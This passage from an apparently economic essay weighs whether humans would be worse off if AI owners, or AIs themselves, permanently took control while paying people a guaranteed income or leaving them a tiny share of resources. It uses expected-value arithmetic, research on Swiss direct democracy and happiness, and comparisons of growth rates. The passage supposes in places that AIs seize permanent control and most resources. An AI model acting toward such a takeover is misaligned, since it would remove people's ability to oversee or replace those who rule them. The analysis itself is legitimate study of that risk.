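Suppose people receive twice what they would have had without AI, but each year there is a 2 percent chance that the rulers will permanently stop the payments. After 35 years, the chance that the payments have continued is only 49 percent, so on average people can expect slightly less than they would have had without AI. That average would be little comfort to someone who had lost everything. A lasting loss of control is much worse than losing one election, because voters who could still replace the rulers might restore the payments a few years later.

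People may also value a say in government for its own sake. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found in 2000 that people in Swiss cantons with more direct democracy were happier, and that foreigners, who couldn't vote there, benefited less. David Dorn and his co-authors later found no reliable link after accounting for cultural differences such as language. The evidence that voting itself makes people happier is therefore weak.

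Another reader of Astral Codex Ten fears that even well-treated humans would be "worthless zoo animals or pets". A pet can be healthy and well fed, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. People who accept this comparison will think no income could make up for such a life. Those who care more about family and friends than about politics may disagree, and Qatar's citizens already live comfortably with little say over their government.

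Most of the world's people don't live in liberal democracies, so many would lose less political control than Americans or Germans would. But without AI they could still hope to gain more of it, through strikes, protests or gradual reform. If human owners of AI, or AIs themselves, took control permanently, that hope would disappear too.

### Would a tiny share be a waste?

Some people who worry about AI object that even a rich and secure humanity would have lost almost everything if it kept only a tiny part of the resources it could have had. If humans kept a millionth of the galaxies that civilization could ever reach, they might live wonderfully, but they could have had a million times more. Some writers on AI risk would call a future acceptable only if it achieved at least a fifth of its potential value.

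This complaint compares one future with AI to a better one, so it doesn't show that people would be worse off than if AI had never existed. For someone alive today, the difference between a millionth and a fifth may matter very little, because she couldn't use most of either. With a risk aversion of 2, raising her consumption from 1,000 to a million times its no-AI level makes a year of her life less than 0.02 percent more valuable.

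The loss looks much larger to someone who wants as many happy people as possible to live in the future. A thousand times more resources could support about a thousand times more people, so on this view humans who settled for a small share would give up an enormous amount of good. How much good would really be lost depends partly on whether the AIs that took the rest had lives worth living.

Over very long periods, the complaint could also apply to the comparison with a world without AI. An economy growing by 2 percent a year would take about 276 years to become as large as one that had grown by 20 percent a year for thirty years. If both eventually reached the same physical limits, they would end up the same size, and the break-even share would return to 100 percent. If humans had accepted a 1 percent share, their descendants would then have a hundredth of what they could have had without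 AI, although nobody alive today would live that long without much better medicine.
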